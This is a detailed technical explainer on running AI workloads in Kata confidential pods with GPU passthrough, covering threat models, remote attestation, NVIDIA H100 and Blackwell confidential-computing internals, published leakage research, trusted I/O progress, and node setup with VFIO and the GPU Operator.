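# GPU passthrough to Kata confidential pods for AI workloads

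## Confidential pods and the problem of adding a GPU

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines. A Kata confidential pod is a Kubernetes workload that runs inside its own small virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory so that whoever operates the hardware cannot read it. AI workloads usually need a GPU. GPU passthrough gives the virtual machine direct use of a physical GPU, instead of an emulated or shared one. The difficulty is doing this without giving the operator a new way to access the virtual machine.

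NVIDIA publishes the main design, a reference architecture that combines Kata Containers, the related Confidential Containers project, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs pods in lightweight virtual machines. The GPU Operator is Kubernetes software that prepares and manages the GPUs on each machine.

In a typical case, a company has trained a proprietary language model, and a bank wants to use it on records that must not leave the bank's data centre. The company will not hand over its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes the usual compromises: a cloud API protects the model owner, while open weights on the customer's own machines protect the customer's data. In the confidential version, the model owner sends encrypted weights to the customer's cluster,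 which receives the decryption key only after proving what it is running. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use this kind of hardware to protect proprietary weights on enterprise premises.

### From shared kernel to confidential VM

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules. It consists of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. The control plane, the set of services that manages the cluster, assigns each pod to a machine, called a node. An agent on that node, the kubelet, then has the container runtime (here containerd) fetch the container images and start the containers.

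An ordinary container is a group of processes running on the host's Linux kernel. The kernel restricts what those processes can see, but every pod on the node shares that kernel, so a flaw in it can let one pod reach the others. An administrator with root access to the host can also read every pod's memory.

Kata gives each pod its own kernel instead of having pods share the host's. When a pod requests Kata, containerd calls the Kata runtime, which starts a guest VM for that pod. A program inside the VM, the Kata agent, then starts the containers. The container image and the Kubernetes workflow stay the same, a point NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser emphasized at the OpenInfra Summit Europe in 2025, as Superuser reported.

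A plain guest VM mostly protects the host from the pod but does little to protect the pod from the host, because the hypervisor, the host program that creates the VM, also supplies its memory and can read it. The customer's administrator could dump that memory and search it for model weights.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX close that gap in hardware. Both encrypt the guest VM's memory under a key that host software never receives, and both stop the hypervisor from altering or swapping the guest's memory pages undetected. AMD manages keys in a separate security processor on the chip and keeps a table of which guest owns which page. Intel places a small signed module between the hypervisor and the guest. The hypervisor still starts the VM, gives it processor time and can shut it down. A VM protected this way is called a confidential VM, and it is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE).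 Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system kernel cannot read its memory, debugging features such as breakpoints do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. Hardware enforcement matters because another kernel module could switch off isolation implemented only in software.

Even when memory is encrypted, an administrator may have easier ways to access a pod's data. Kubernetes normally lets an administrator run commands inside a running container, with no need to read its memory, so the Kata agent enforces a fixed policy on which host requests it carries out. A normal node also downloads and unpacks container images on the host, where an administrator could inspect or change them. In NVIDIA's architecture, the guest VM downloads and unpacks the images instead.

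### Proving it from a distance

The model owner has no access to the customer's machine, so it needs remote attestation to tell a real confidential VM from an ordinary one that an administrator has set up to look like it. As the guest VM starts, the processor records measurements (cryptographic hashes of the software loaded into it) and on request signs them with a key that traces back to AMD or Intel. A verifier that the model owner trusts checks the signature and compares the measurements with values approved in advance. If they match, a key service releases the decryption key, and the guest VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. NVIDIA's architecture uses an open-source service called Trustee for both verification and key release. A valid result establishes which software started and on what hardware, but approved software can still have bugs. The scheme also fails if the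 hardware's signing key leaks, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the integrity of that key among the guarantees a service provider has to make.

### Who is trusted with what

The threat model in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* extends this to anyone with privileged access to the platform, including the storage, network and support teams. None of them should be able to use their normal privileges to see model weights, model keys or decrypted memory, or to see prompts and outputs while the pod is processing them.

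The Kubernetes control plane is harder to guard against because it still has to schedule pods and pass them settings, so the design limits its influence but doesn't remove it. NVIDIA warns that environment variables and ConfigMaps, the two usual ways of passing settings to a pod, can be manipulated unless they arrive as sealed secrets through Trustee. For example, if the model owner's serving code reads an ordinary environment variable to decide where to write its logs, the customer's administrator can redirect them.

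Several kinds of attack fall outside the model altogether, and how much each matters depends on who is hiding what from whom.

Availability is the least troubling exclusion here. The platform operator can delete the pod, cut its network or refuse to schedule it, but a customer who does this as the operator only loses a service it is paying for.

NVIDIA places most physical attacks out of scope and advises keeping the hosts in physically secure data centres. This advice is sensible when a tenant rents machines from a cloud provider, but in the on-premises case the data centre belongs to the party from whom the model owner is hiding the weights, so its physical security does not protect the model owner. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need either of its two highest security levels,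 but it requires the TEE to include protections against physical attack, which NVIDIA does not promise in its threat model.

The documents differ on side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or memory access patterns. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that hardware isolation protects against them, while NVIDIA says that its architecture does not. NVIDIA's narrower claim is the one to plan around when deploying this stack.

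The last exclusion, the application itself, mainly affects the customer. Confidential computing does not prevent data leaks from vulnerable inference code, a malicious image supplied by the model owner, or an application that logs every prompt. Red Hat, which sells its own version of the stack, describes the data owner as protected from the model owner as well as from the platform. That is true only with further measures, because the model owner typically writes the serving code, which processes every prompt in plaintext. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on network paths and logging rules, and it accepts that high-assurance deployments may still call for source review or an outside audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a customer has to trust the model owner explicitly unless it can audit where its data goes. A customer running the pod in its own data centre does have one strong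 safeguard, because it controls the network and can block outgoing traffic.

The customer is running someone else's closed code next to its own systems. Even without encryption, the guest VM also benefits the customer by keeping that code away from the host kernel.

### Why a GPU breaks the arrangement

The protections described so far cover memory attached to the CPU. Most of a large model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. The guest VM reaches the GPU over PCIe, a bus that the host configures and controls.

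After the guest VM decrypts the weights, they sit in encrypted CPU memory and have to be moved to the GPU. An ordinary PCIe device cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so the guest would have to copy the weights into memory that the host can also read. They would then cross the bus unencrypted and end up in GPU memory that the CPU's encryption does not cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this transfer as the main problem with accelerators. The second problem they identify is that the accelerator's own debugging and measuring features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, offer a way around the boundary.

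According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, the GPU Operator installs the NVIDIA driver on the host of an ordinary GPU node, along with a toolkit that lets containers reach the GPU. This makes the problem worse because programs in every GPU container then depend on a driver in the host kernel, which a confidential pod must not trust.

A confidential node therefore gets a different set of components. The NVIDIA driver runs inside the guest VM, and the Operator installs no GPU driver on the host. The Operator binds each GPU to VFIO, the Linux framework that hands a PCI device to a virtual machine and limits which memory the device can reach. It also switches the GPU into confidential mode. One drawback for whoever runs the cluster is that NVIDIA's component list for confidential nodes omits its standard GPU monitoring tools, which the Operator puts on ordinary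 nodes.

Moving the driver into the guest VM takes the host's software out of the path, but it doesn't protect data on the bus or in the GPU's memory. It also doesn't assure the guest that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the right mode, because the host controls what the guest sees on the bus. The GPU itself has to provide these protections.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways for an accelerator with its own TEE to receive secret data. In the first, only the accelerator holds the decryption key, and the CPU just passes along ciphertext. In the second, the CPU and the accelerator each have a TEE, with an encrypted channel between them, so the CPU side decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. The Kata stack uses the second design, because Trustee delivers the model key to the guest VM. The weights are therefore only as safe as the weaker of the two environments,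 and the model owner needs proof from both chips before releasing anything.

### Release history and current support

NVIDIA first offered GPU support for confidential pods in 2023, as a technology preview in the GPU Operator. NVIDIA (2024) formally released the confidential computing features of the H100, its Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, in February 2024. The preview allowed one GPU per pod and supported only local attestation, in which a verifier inside the guest VM checked the GPU before the containers started. If the check failed, the containers still started, but programs that tried to use the GPU hit an error. This was of little use to a remote model owner, because the result stayed on the customer's machine and no key's release depended on it.

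The Operator's 25.10 release included remote attestation through Trustee, but NVIDIA's *Early Access* describes the release as unfit for production. It worked only on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and still passed only one GPU, an H100 or H200, to each pod. It supported new installations but not upgrades of existing clusters.

Version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture became generally available in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. It added support for Intel TDX and for two GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000. It also allowed several GPUs in one guest VM on some platforms. Research and trial use is free, but production use requires a licence.

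A preview build of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* lists support for the HGX B300 platform and for Ubuntu 26.04 as a host system in version 1.1.0. The release notes on NVIDIA's main documentation site stop at 1.0.0, so it is safer to treat 1.1.0 as forthcoming. Newer versions of the components are already out. NVIDIA validated 1.0.0 with Kata Containers 3.29 and GPU Operator 26.3.1, but the Operator has since reached 26.7.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that product. Kata replaced its runtime with one written in Rust in July 2026 (Vancsa, 2026, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*) and has since released version 4.4.0. A cluster with the newest Kata is therefore running a combination of versions that NVIDIA did not validate for 1.0.0.

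Red Hat's support has also changed since NVIDIA wrote its pages. Red Hat builds the same kind of stack on OpenShift, its commercial Kubernetes distribution. Version 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers fully supported CPU-only confidential pods on bare metal, but offered confidential GPUs as a Technology Preview, Red Hat's label for features not yet ready for production. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* still lists confidential GPUs as a Technology Preview. But by August 2026, Red Hat had announced version 1.13, which makes confidential GPU pods on bare metal generally available and supports several GPUs on a DGX B200 system with Intel TDX. Confidential GPU pods on Microsoft Azure remain a Technology Preview.

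## How an H100 protects data in confidential mode

The host can access most of an ordinary GPU's memory and controls. An H100 in confidential computing mode (CC mode) blocks most of that access and encrypts the data it exchanges with the guest VM. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed outside account. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, added logging to NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only open-source part of the system, and ran experiments on H100s. They filled some of the remaining gaps from NVIDIA's patents and talks. Several steps happen inside closed firmware, and the team's account of those steps is partly informed guesswork, which they label as such.

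### Starting the GPU

CC mode is a setting stored on the card, and changes take effect at the next reset. During that reset, according to the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a lock blocks all access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it, along with the registers and the small memories on the chip. The firmware also sets up a firewall against the host.

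Besides its compute cores, the H100 has several small control processors. They start one after another, and each checks the signature on the next one's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code in its boot ROM checks its firmware, and on boards with a separate Microchip security controller, that controller also checks it.

The NVIDIA driver in the guest VM then sends the FSP a command to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The command includes the location of the GSP's first piece of firmware in system memory, along with its hash, public key and signature. The FSP verifies and starts this firmware, which then fetches, verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware. Finally, the GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that checks signed commands and decrypts data. This last step happens entirely inside the GPU, so Gu and colleagues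 could only assume that it follows the same pattern.

The GSP's firmware is therefore part of the driver package, and in a confidential pod it comes from the guest VM's image. The host's administrator can still rewrite the firmware stored on the card, but the GPU runs only code that NVIDIA has signed. An old version with a known vulnerability can still have a valid signature, so the guest VM also needs a signed report of what the GPU is running, which a later section covers.

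### One secret and 44 keys

The driver and the GSP next open a secure session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys with it. They agree on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value, and both arrive at the same secret. Someone recording the PCIe bus sees only the public values and cannot compute the secret from them.

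A Diffie-Hellman exchange alone does not establish who is at the other end. A malicious host could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, and pass messages between them. The GPU's certificate is there to prevent this.

From the shared master secret, the driver and the GPU derive a separate key for each engine, purpose and direction. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on the H100:

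| Engine | Keys | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | One encryption key and one signing key each for applications, for the kernel driver and for memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines, each with a key per direction for applications and a key per direction for the kernel driver |

Most of the keys are for the copy engines, which move data between the guest VM and the GPU. Separate keys limit what an attacker can do with captured traffic. A message that the guest VM encrypted for one copy engine can't be decrypted by another, or by the guest VM if it is sent back, because each engine and direction has its own key. Application code also never needs the kernel driver's keys.

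The keys last only as long as the session. Nertney explains that the GPU will not open a second session until it has been reset, which wipes its memory. An administrator who detaches the GPU from a running pod and attaches it to another VM therefore gets a GPU with empty memory. Because of this rule, the guest VM must keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU, since unloading it destroys the session keys.

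### What the host can still reach

In CC mode, the GPU divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example of the protected share. The protected region, which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region, holds the model weights, prompts and intermediate results while the GPU works on them.

PCIe devices expose their registers and memory through address windows called Base Address Registers, or BARs. In passthrough, VFIO on the host can use the same windows as the guest VM. On an H100 outside CC mode, a host administrator could therefore read GPU memory through one window and change the GPU's settings through another, BAR0. In CC mode, the firewall blocks access to the protected region and hides most of the registers.

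The GPU also restricts its own engines. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt it on the way out and check and decrypt it on the way in. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't simply write plaintext weights to unprotected memory for the host to read.

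Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by acting as a hostile host. They read all 16 MB of the BAR0 window on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in CC mode. They read 4 bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads per GPU. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. In CC mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error code. The remaining 1,042 reads, about 0.02%, returned a non-zero value.

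This is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything, but a zero could mean that a register is either blocked or empty. The scan also only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to. The purpose of the 1,042 visible locations is mostly unknown because NVIDIA doesn't document its registers. The host needs some access to manage the card, but Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each exposed register is for.

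The card can also be reached by routes other than PCIe. Servers usually have a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor and repair the machine remotely. According to Nertney, CC mode lets this controller read only general information about the card's health. It also disables the JTAG debugging port and the performance counters. Developers who need the counters can use a separate devtools mode, but it is unsuitable for real secrets.

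### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

The firewall controls who can access the protected region, but the data there is plaintext on an H100, as Nertney states explicitly. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the GPU chip, where NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical tools such as a probe inserted into a bus. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and tap the connections inside. Gu and colleagues describe such an attack as highly impractical, and it falls outside the threat model.

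Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 adds HBM encryption, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the closely related B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their introduction describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of encrypted boundaries includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and the NVLink connections between GPUs.

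Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) describe encryption between the GPU and its external memory for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, but do not mention it for the B200. A plausible reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board around the GPU, where someone holding the card can reach the connections much more easily than inside a sealed package like the B200's. It is safest to assume that HBM on the B200 is also unencrypted unless NVIDIA states otherwise. Unencrypted memory matters most on a customer's own premises, where the customer has physical access to the card.

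### Following a block of weights to the GPU

After the guest VM receives the model key, it decrypts a block of weights into its private memory. The GPU can't read the block there, because the CPU lets devices access only pages that the guest VM has marked as shared. The guest VM therefore sets up a staging buffer in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, and writes only ciphertext to it.

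The transfer has four steps:

1. NVIDIA's CUDA software in the guest VM encrypts the block with a copy engine's host-to-device key. The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, and it also produces an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and the ciphertext.
2. CUDA places the ciphertext and tag in the staging buffer.
3. The copy engine on the GPU reads them across the PCIe bus.
4. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags match, it decrypts the block into the protected region. If someone has altered the ciphertext, they differ and the transfer fails.

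The compute cores work on plaintext at full speed. Results return by the same route as the input. The copy engine encrypts them with its device-to-host key, and CUDA decrypts them.

CUDA is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not observe every step. They replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a modified copy, recorded CUDA's calls to it, and matched the keys in those calls to the SPDM session keys. Asad and Grunseid confirmed on a B200 that data sent from the GPU is decrypted in the guest VM. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB to the VM, they counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, roughly half a megabyte per call.

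Encrypting in software limits the transfer speed. Nertney put it at about 4 GB/s for the H100 in 2023. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on the B200, but with a newer CPU and driver, so the GPU may account for little of the gain. Loading 70 GB of weights takes about 18 seconds at the first rate and 7 seconds at the second. Extra CPU threads don't help, because each GPU's session runs its encryption on one core at a time. In the B200 test, transfers to the GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one thread and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

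A model server loads its weights once, so the time taken to send commands matters more in daily use. Commands to the GPU also pass through protected channels, and Asad and Grunseid found that each submission took 15.7 microseconds in CC mode and 3.45 outside it. In a synthetic test that imitated text generation, each step took 2.41 times as long in CC mode as outside it when every operation was submitted separately, as is usual. Using CUDA graphs to record the whole step in advance and submit it once cut the ratio to 1.04.

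This helps explain why published overheads vary so much. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4–8% throughput loss on an H100 running the small Llama 2 7B model, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid report overheads of about 1–3% for well-configured B200 servers and 30–40% for some standard configurations.

### How long the session keys last

AES-GCM requires a different number, called an initialization vector (IV), for each message encrypted under the same key. If two messages share a key and an IV, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and learn how the plaintexts differ, and may also be able to forge messages. The H100 avoids repeats by having the sender increase its IV after every message. The receiver keeps its own count, so if an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, the receiver rejects it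 because the tag doesn't match the new IV.

Each key can therefore encrypt only a limited number of messages. The IV is 96 bits long, and Nertney gives the maximum as 2^96 − 1 values, after which the software must replace the key. Using them all would take more than 10^17 years at 20,000 messages a second, roughly the rate needed to move half-megabyte blocks at 10 GB/s. But the usable number may be far smaller, because NVIDIA describes its IVs as deterministic, and in the standard deterministic scheme one part of the IV identifies the sender and only the rest counts messages. In its release notes, NVIDIA treats running out of IVs as a real possibility.

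The more data one key encrypts, the easier it is in principle to tell the ciphertext from random noise. The attacker's advantage in doing so grows with the square of the volume. A key used constantly at 10 GB/s for a year would encrypt about 2^54 blocks of 16 bytes, and the usual estimate puts the attacker's advantage at that volume on the order of one in a million. Telling ciphertext from noise is still far from recovering the key or the weights, and a typical inference server moves much less data. NVIDIA leaves users to decide how much risk to accept.

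NVIDIA's documents differ on key replacement, or rotation. Nertney's white paper describes it as automatic, but includes a disclaimer that early software might not support everything in the paper. NVIDIA's February 2024 release notes listed rotation as missing. If the IVs ran out, transfers would fail and the application would crash, and only restarting the confidential VM would provide new keys.

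NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list key rotation as unsupported on both Blackwell products and in Protected PCIe mode, which a later section covers. The notes list no such exception for a single Hopper GPU, and NVIDIA advises frequent rotation in the modes that support it. This implies that a single H100 can now rotate its keys, although NVIDIA doesn't say so outright.

Without rotation, a Kata user has to replace the pod, because each guest VM belongs to one pod. The new guest VM must then pass the hardware checks, obtain the model key and load the weights. Anyone running a service for months would want a second pod ready to take over.

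### What leaks around the encryption

Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the guest VM and the GPU. The main contents were encrypted wherever they could observe them, but some supporting information stays exposed in shared memory.

| Path | What the host can observe or change | Consequence, according to Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Address table, queue pointers and message headers | Some command types become recognisable, and an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
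| Memory transfers through the GSP | Transfer time | Large transfers stand out from small ones |
| Memory-fault reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Memory management between CPU and GPU | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals | Possible partial loss of integrity, though SEC2 rejects altered commands |
| Memory wiping | Wiping commands and completion signals | An attacker can watch the wiping and falsify the signals |
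| CUDA data and program launches | Unknown, because the software is closed | No finding, only an account of what should be protected |

The driver encrypts the contents of each command in the command queue but leaves the header readable, along with a table of the memory addresses that the queue uses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker's program on the host can easily find it in the guest VM's memory by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with that page's own address. The attacker can then follow the queue and read each header. A header that gives a length of more than one element often reveals the command's type.

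The host can also write to this memory. Gu and colleagues warn that changing the queue's pointers could reorder commands or make the GPU skip some, but they do not report an attack that changed a program's results. They propose encrypting the headers and pointers as well.

The timing result comes from 4,394 transfers recorded between the driver and the GSP over the whole life of one confidential VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. This is a weak signal, and learning anything about a prompt from it would require a further attack, which the paper does not demonstrate.

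The problems in memory management and wiping both come from SEC2, which can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt. Normally, the driver gives the GPU work by writing commands in system memory and updating a pointer, and the GPU reads them. In CC mode, the command queues have to be inside the protected region, where the driver can't write, so the driver starts by sending signed commands to SEC2 through shared memory. SEC2 checks the signatures and uses the commands to set up 16 pairs of secure channels with queues in protected memory. Later commands travel encrypted, and each pair repeatedly decrypts the next command and runs it.

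The first commands are signed and contain no secrets, but SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected. An attacker could point SEC2 at different commands, though the signature check should stop any that the attacker wrote or altered. When the running guest VM frees memory, a false completion signal during wiping could lead the driver to treat that memory as clean too early. The reset still wipes everything when the GPU passes to another VM.

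None of the six findings directly exposes model weights or prompts, but both travel through CUDA, the path Gu and colleagues could inspect least. They confirmed which keys CUDA obtains, but only speculated about how it protects program arguments and launch settings.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and the paper includes no reply. They also noted that newer drivers give memory wiping its own signing and encryption keys. It previously shared a signing key with other driver commands. The encryption key is not yet in use, which may mean that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the wiping commands later.

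### Trusted I/O and the end of the staging buffer

Gu and colleagues trace much of this to older driver code that NVIDIA has to adapt piece by piece. Because the GPU can't read the guest VM's private memory, developers must decide whether each pointer, header and signal needs encryption, and they can miss some that do. Trusted I/O would remove the cause by letting a verified GPU read and write that memory directly.

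A PCIe standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets out how a confidential VM accepts a device. Trusted software or firmware on the CPU side first authenticates the device through SPDM. The two ends of the PCIe link then turn on IDE, which encrypts and authenticates traffic in hardware. The device locks its configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed, and the guest VM checks the device's identity and measurements. If the guest VM accepts the device, the CPU gives the device access to the VM's private memory. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

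With trusted I/O, the copy engine would request a block of weights directly from private memory, and the CPU's memory controller would decrypt it. The PCIe hardware would then encrypt the block for transit and decrypt it at the GPU. This would remove the staging buffer and the AES work on CPU cores. AMD expects better I/O performance from direct access. The driver could also keep its queues and signals in private memory, which would close several of the leaks in the table, though an observer could still measure timing. However, the guest VM would open its private memory to the device, so accepting a fake or compromised device would do more damage than it does today.

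Support was only partly in place by 2026. The Linux kernel gained a common framework in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with link encryption for AMD's SEV-TIO but only skeleton support for assigning a device to a guest. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, set out four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, secure memory access, and device attestation. The patches belonged to the second phase. The staging buffer is needed until the third, which requires changes to KVM, the Linux hypervisor, and to the code that controls device access to memory. A proposal from May 2025, archived as Patchew's *[RFC PATCH 00/30] Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*, has 30 patches for these changes and also modifies VFIO.

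NVIDIA's driver has to support trusted I/O too. According to the driver 590 release notes, which Gu and colleagues cite, both Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid found the same in June 2026 with driver 595 on a B200, even though their kernel, Linux 7.0.9, was newer than the one that introduced the framework. Gu and colleagues expect NVIDIA to introduce trusted I/O with Blackwell, so the H100 may never get it.

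Kata can't supply the missing parts because it relies on the host's hypervisor and VFIO to attach the GPU and on NVIDIA's driver to use it. Anyone planning a confidential Kata pod in late 2026 should therefore assume that its GPU traffic will go through a staging buffer, on Blackwell as well as the H100.

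## Preparing the node: GPU mode, VFIO and the GPU Operator

Before a confidential pod can use a GPU, software on the host has to detach the card from any host driver, put it into CC mode and report it to Kubernetes as available. The GPU Operator does most of this, but an administrator first has to enable some processor and Linux kernel features.

### How VFIO hands over a GPU

A GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write system memory without involving the CPU's cores. This is dangerous when a virtual machine controls the GPU, because a program in the VM could tell the GPU to overwrite the host's kernel. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), a part of the processor, prevents this by looking up every address a device uses in a table and blocking the access if the table has no entry for it. When the host passes a GPU to a VM, VFIO adds entries for that VM's memory,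 and no other system memory, to the GPU's table.

The IOMMU can only check traffic that reaches it, and two cards behind the same PCIe switch may be able to send data directly to each other. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, each the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from the rest. VFIO won't assign a GPU to a VM while a host driver is using another device in the GPU's group. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) routes traffic between cards through the IOMMU, which usually leaves each GPU in its own group.

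According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers*, administrators have to enable ACS in the BIOS, where some AMD systems list it under Advanced Error Reporting. They may also have to add `amd_iommu=on` or `intel_iommu=on` to the kernel boot arguments. If `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` contains numbered entries after a reboot, the IOMMU is active.

The IOMMU protects the host and its other tenants from the pod. The host fills in the IOMMU's tables, so a confidential VM relies instead on the CPU's own memory protection to guard against the host.

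Only one Linux driver can control a PCI device at a time. On an ordinary GPU node, that is NVIDIA's driver. For passthrough, vfio-pci replaces it. This small driver only gives a host program access to the card's registers, memory windows and interrupts. Here that program is QEMU, which runs the guest VM. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest operates the card through the access QEMU sets up.

An NVIDIA driver left on the host can stop vfio-pci from binding to the GPU. According to Cozystack's *GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver*, written for users of that open-source cloud platform, if the Operator's driver manager finds an existing host driver, it labels the node `pre-installed` and exits, and passthrough fails. The manager's force-reinstall option doesn't override this check, so the administrator has to remove the driver by hand. Running `lspci -nnk -d 10de:`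 on the host should then show vfio-pci as the driver in use for each NVIDIA card.

VFIO has two interfaces for programs such as QEMU. The older one works with whole groups and gives each group a file, `/dev/vfio/<group number>`. The newer one, iommufd, manages the IOMMU's tables separately and gives each device its own file, such as `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`, as Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* illustrates. The Kata stack uses iommufd. The 2025 kernel patches for trusted I/O also build on it, so a later move away from the staging buffer would probably depend on it.

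iommufd can't yet map the memory windows of PCI devices, so NVIDIA doesn't support peer-to-peer DMA in this stack. Peer-to-peer DMA lets one PCI device read or write another's memory directly. Without it, for example, a network card can't deliver data straight into the GPU. QEMU logs a "Bad address" warning for each GPU when the VM starts, which NVIDIA says is harmless.

### What the host has to run

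NVIDIA validated version 1.0.0 of its reference architecture, released in May 2026, on a narrow set of hosts. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* give these requirements:

| Component | Validated version |
|---|---|
| AMD processor | EPYC 7003 (Milan) or 9004 (Genoa), with SEV-SNP |
| Intel processor | Xeon Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids, with TDX |
| Host system | Ubuntu 25.10 |
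| Host kernel | 6.17 or later |
| containerd | 2.2.2 |
| Kubernetes | 1.32 or later |
| QEMU | 10.1, with additional patches |

The stack has to run directly on the physical machine because NVIDIA doesn't support running it inside another VM. NVIDIA also supports only containerd as the container runtime. *Reference Implementations* is less strict about the containerd version, allowing 2.2.2 or later. According to Kata Containers, the Kata project runs its own NVIDIA tests on version 2.1, so versions that NVIDIA hasn't validated can also work.

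Intel and AMD hosts can now use Ubuntu's default kernel. For single-GPU passthrough on Blackwell, NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver had specified a vendor's modified 6.12 kernel on Intel hosts and version 6.11 on AMD hosts.

Ubuntu 25.10 is a weak point for production use because it is an interim release, which Canonical supports for only nine months, and its regular updates ended in July 2026. NVIDIA's draft notes for version 1.1.0 add Ubuntu 26.04, containerd 2.3 and Kata 3.31.0. Until NVIDIA publishes that version, administrators must choose between a validated host that no longer gets security fixes and a maintained one that NVIDIA hasn't formally validated. The customer bears most of this risk, since the design assumes that the host may be hostile to the model owner.

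Kubernetes 1.32 also needs two kubelet settings turned on. The first, `KubeletPodResourcesGet`, lets the Kata runtime look up which GPU Kubernetes has assigned to a pod. Without it, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*, the pod stays in the `ContainerCreating` state with a "device cold plug failed" error. It is on by default from version 1.34. The second, `RuntimeClassInImageCriApi`, lets a node prepare container images differently for different kinds of pod. It has been available since version 1.29 but is still off by default.

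### The GPU Operator's components

The Operator selects the software for each node based on the node's labels, which are Kubernetes key-value tags. The administrator sets `nvidia.com/gpu.workload.config=vm-passthrough` on the nodes meant for confidential pods, or makes `vm-passthrough` the default for the whole cluster. The administrator must also select Kata in the Operator's settings, because the default for virtual machines is KubeVirt, which runs conventional VMs on Kubernetes.

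The resulting node has little in common with an ordinary GPU node:

| Job | Ordinary GPU node | Confidential node |
|---|---|---|
| Detect hardware | Node Feature Discovery, GPU Feature Discovery | Node Feature Discovery |
| Provide the GPU driver | Driver Manager, on the host | None on the host, because the guest VM has its own |
| Connect containers to the GPU | Container Toolkit | Kata software in the guest VM |
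| Advertise GPUs to Kubernetes | Device Plugin | Kata Sandbox Device Plugin |
| Bind GPUs to vfio-pci | None | VFIO Manager |
| Set the CC mode | None | Confidential Computing Manager |
| Monitor GPUs | DCGM and DCGM Exporter | None |
| Split one GPU into several | MIG Manager | None, because CC mode doesn't support it |

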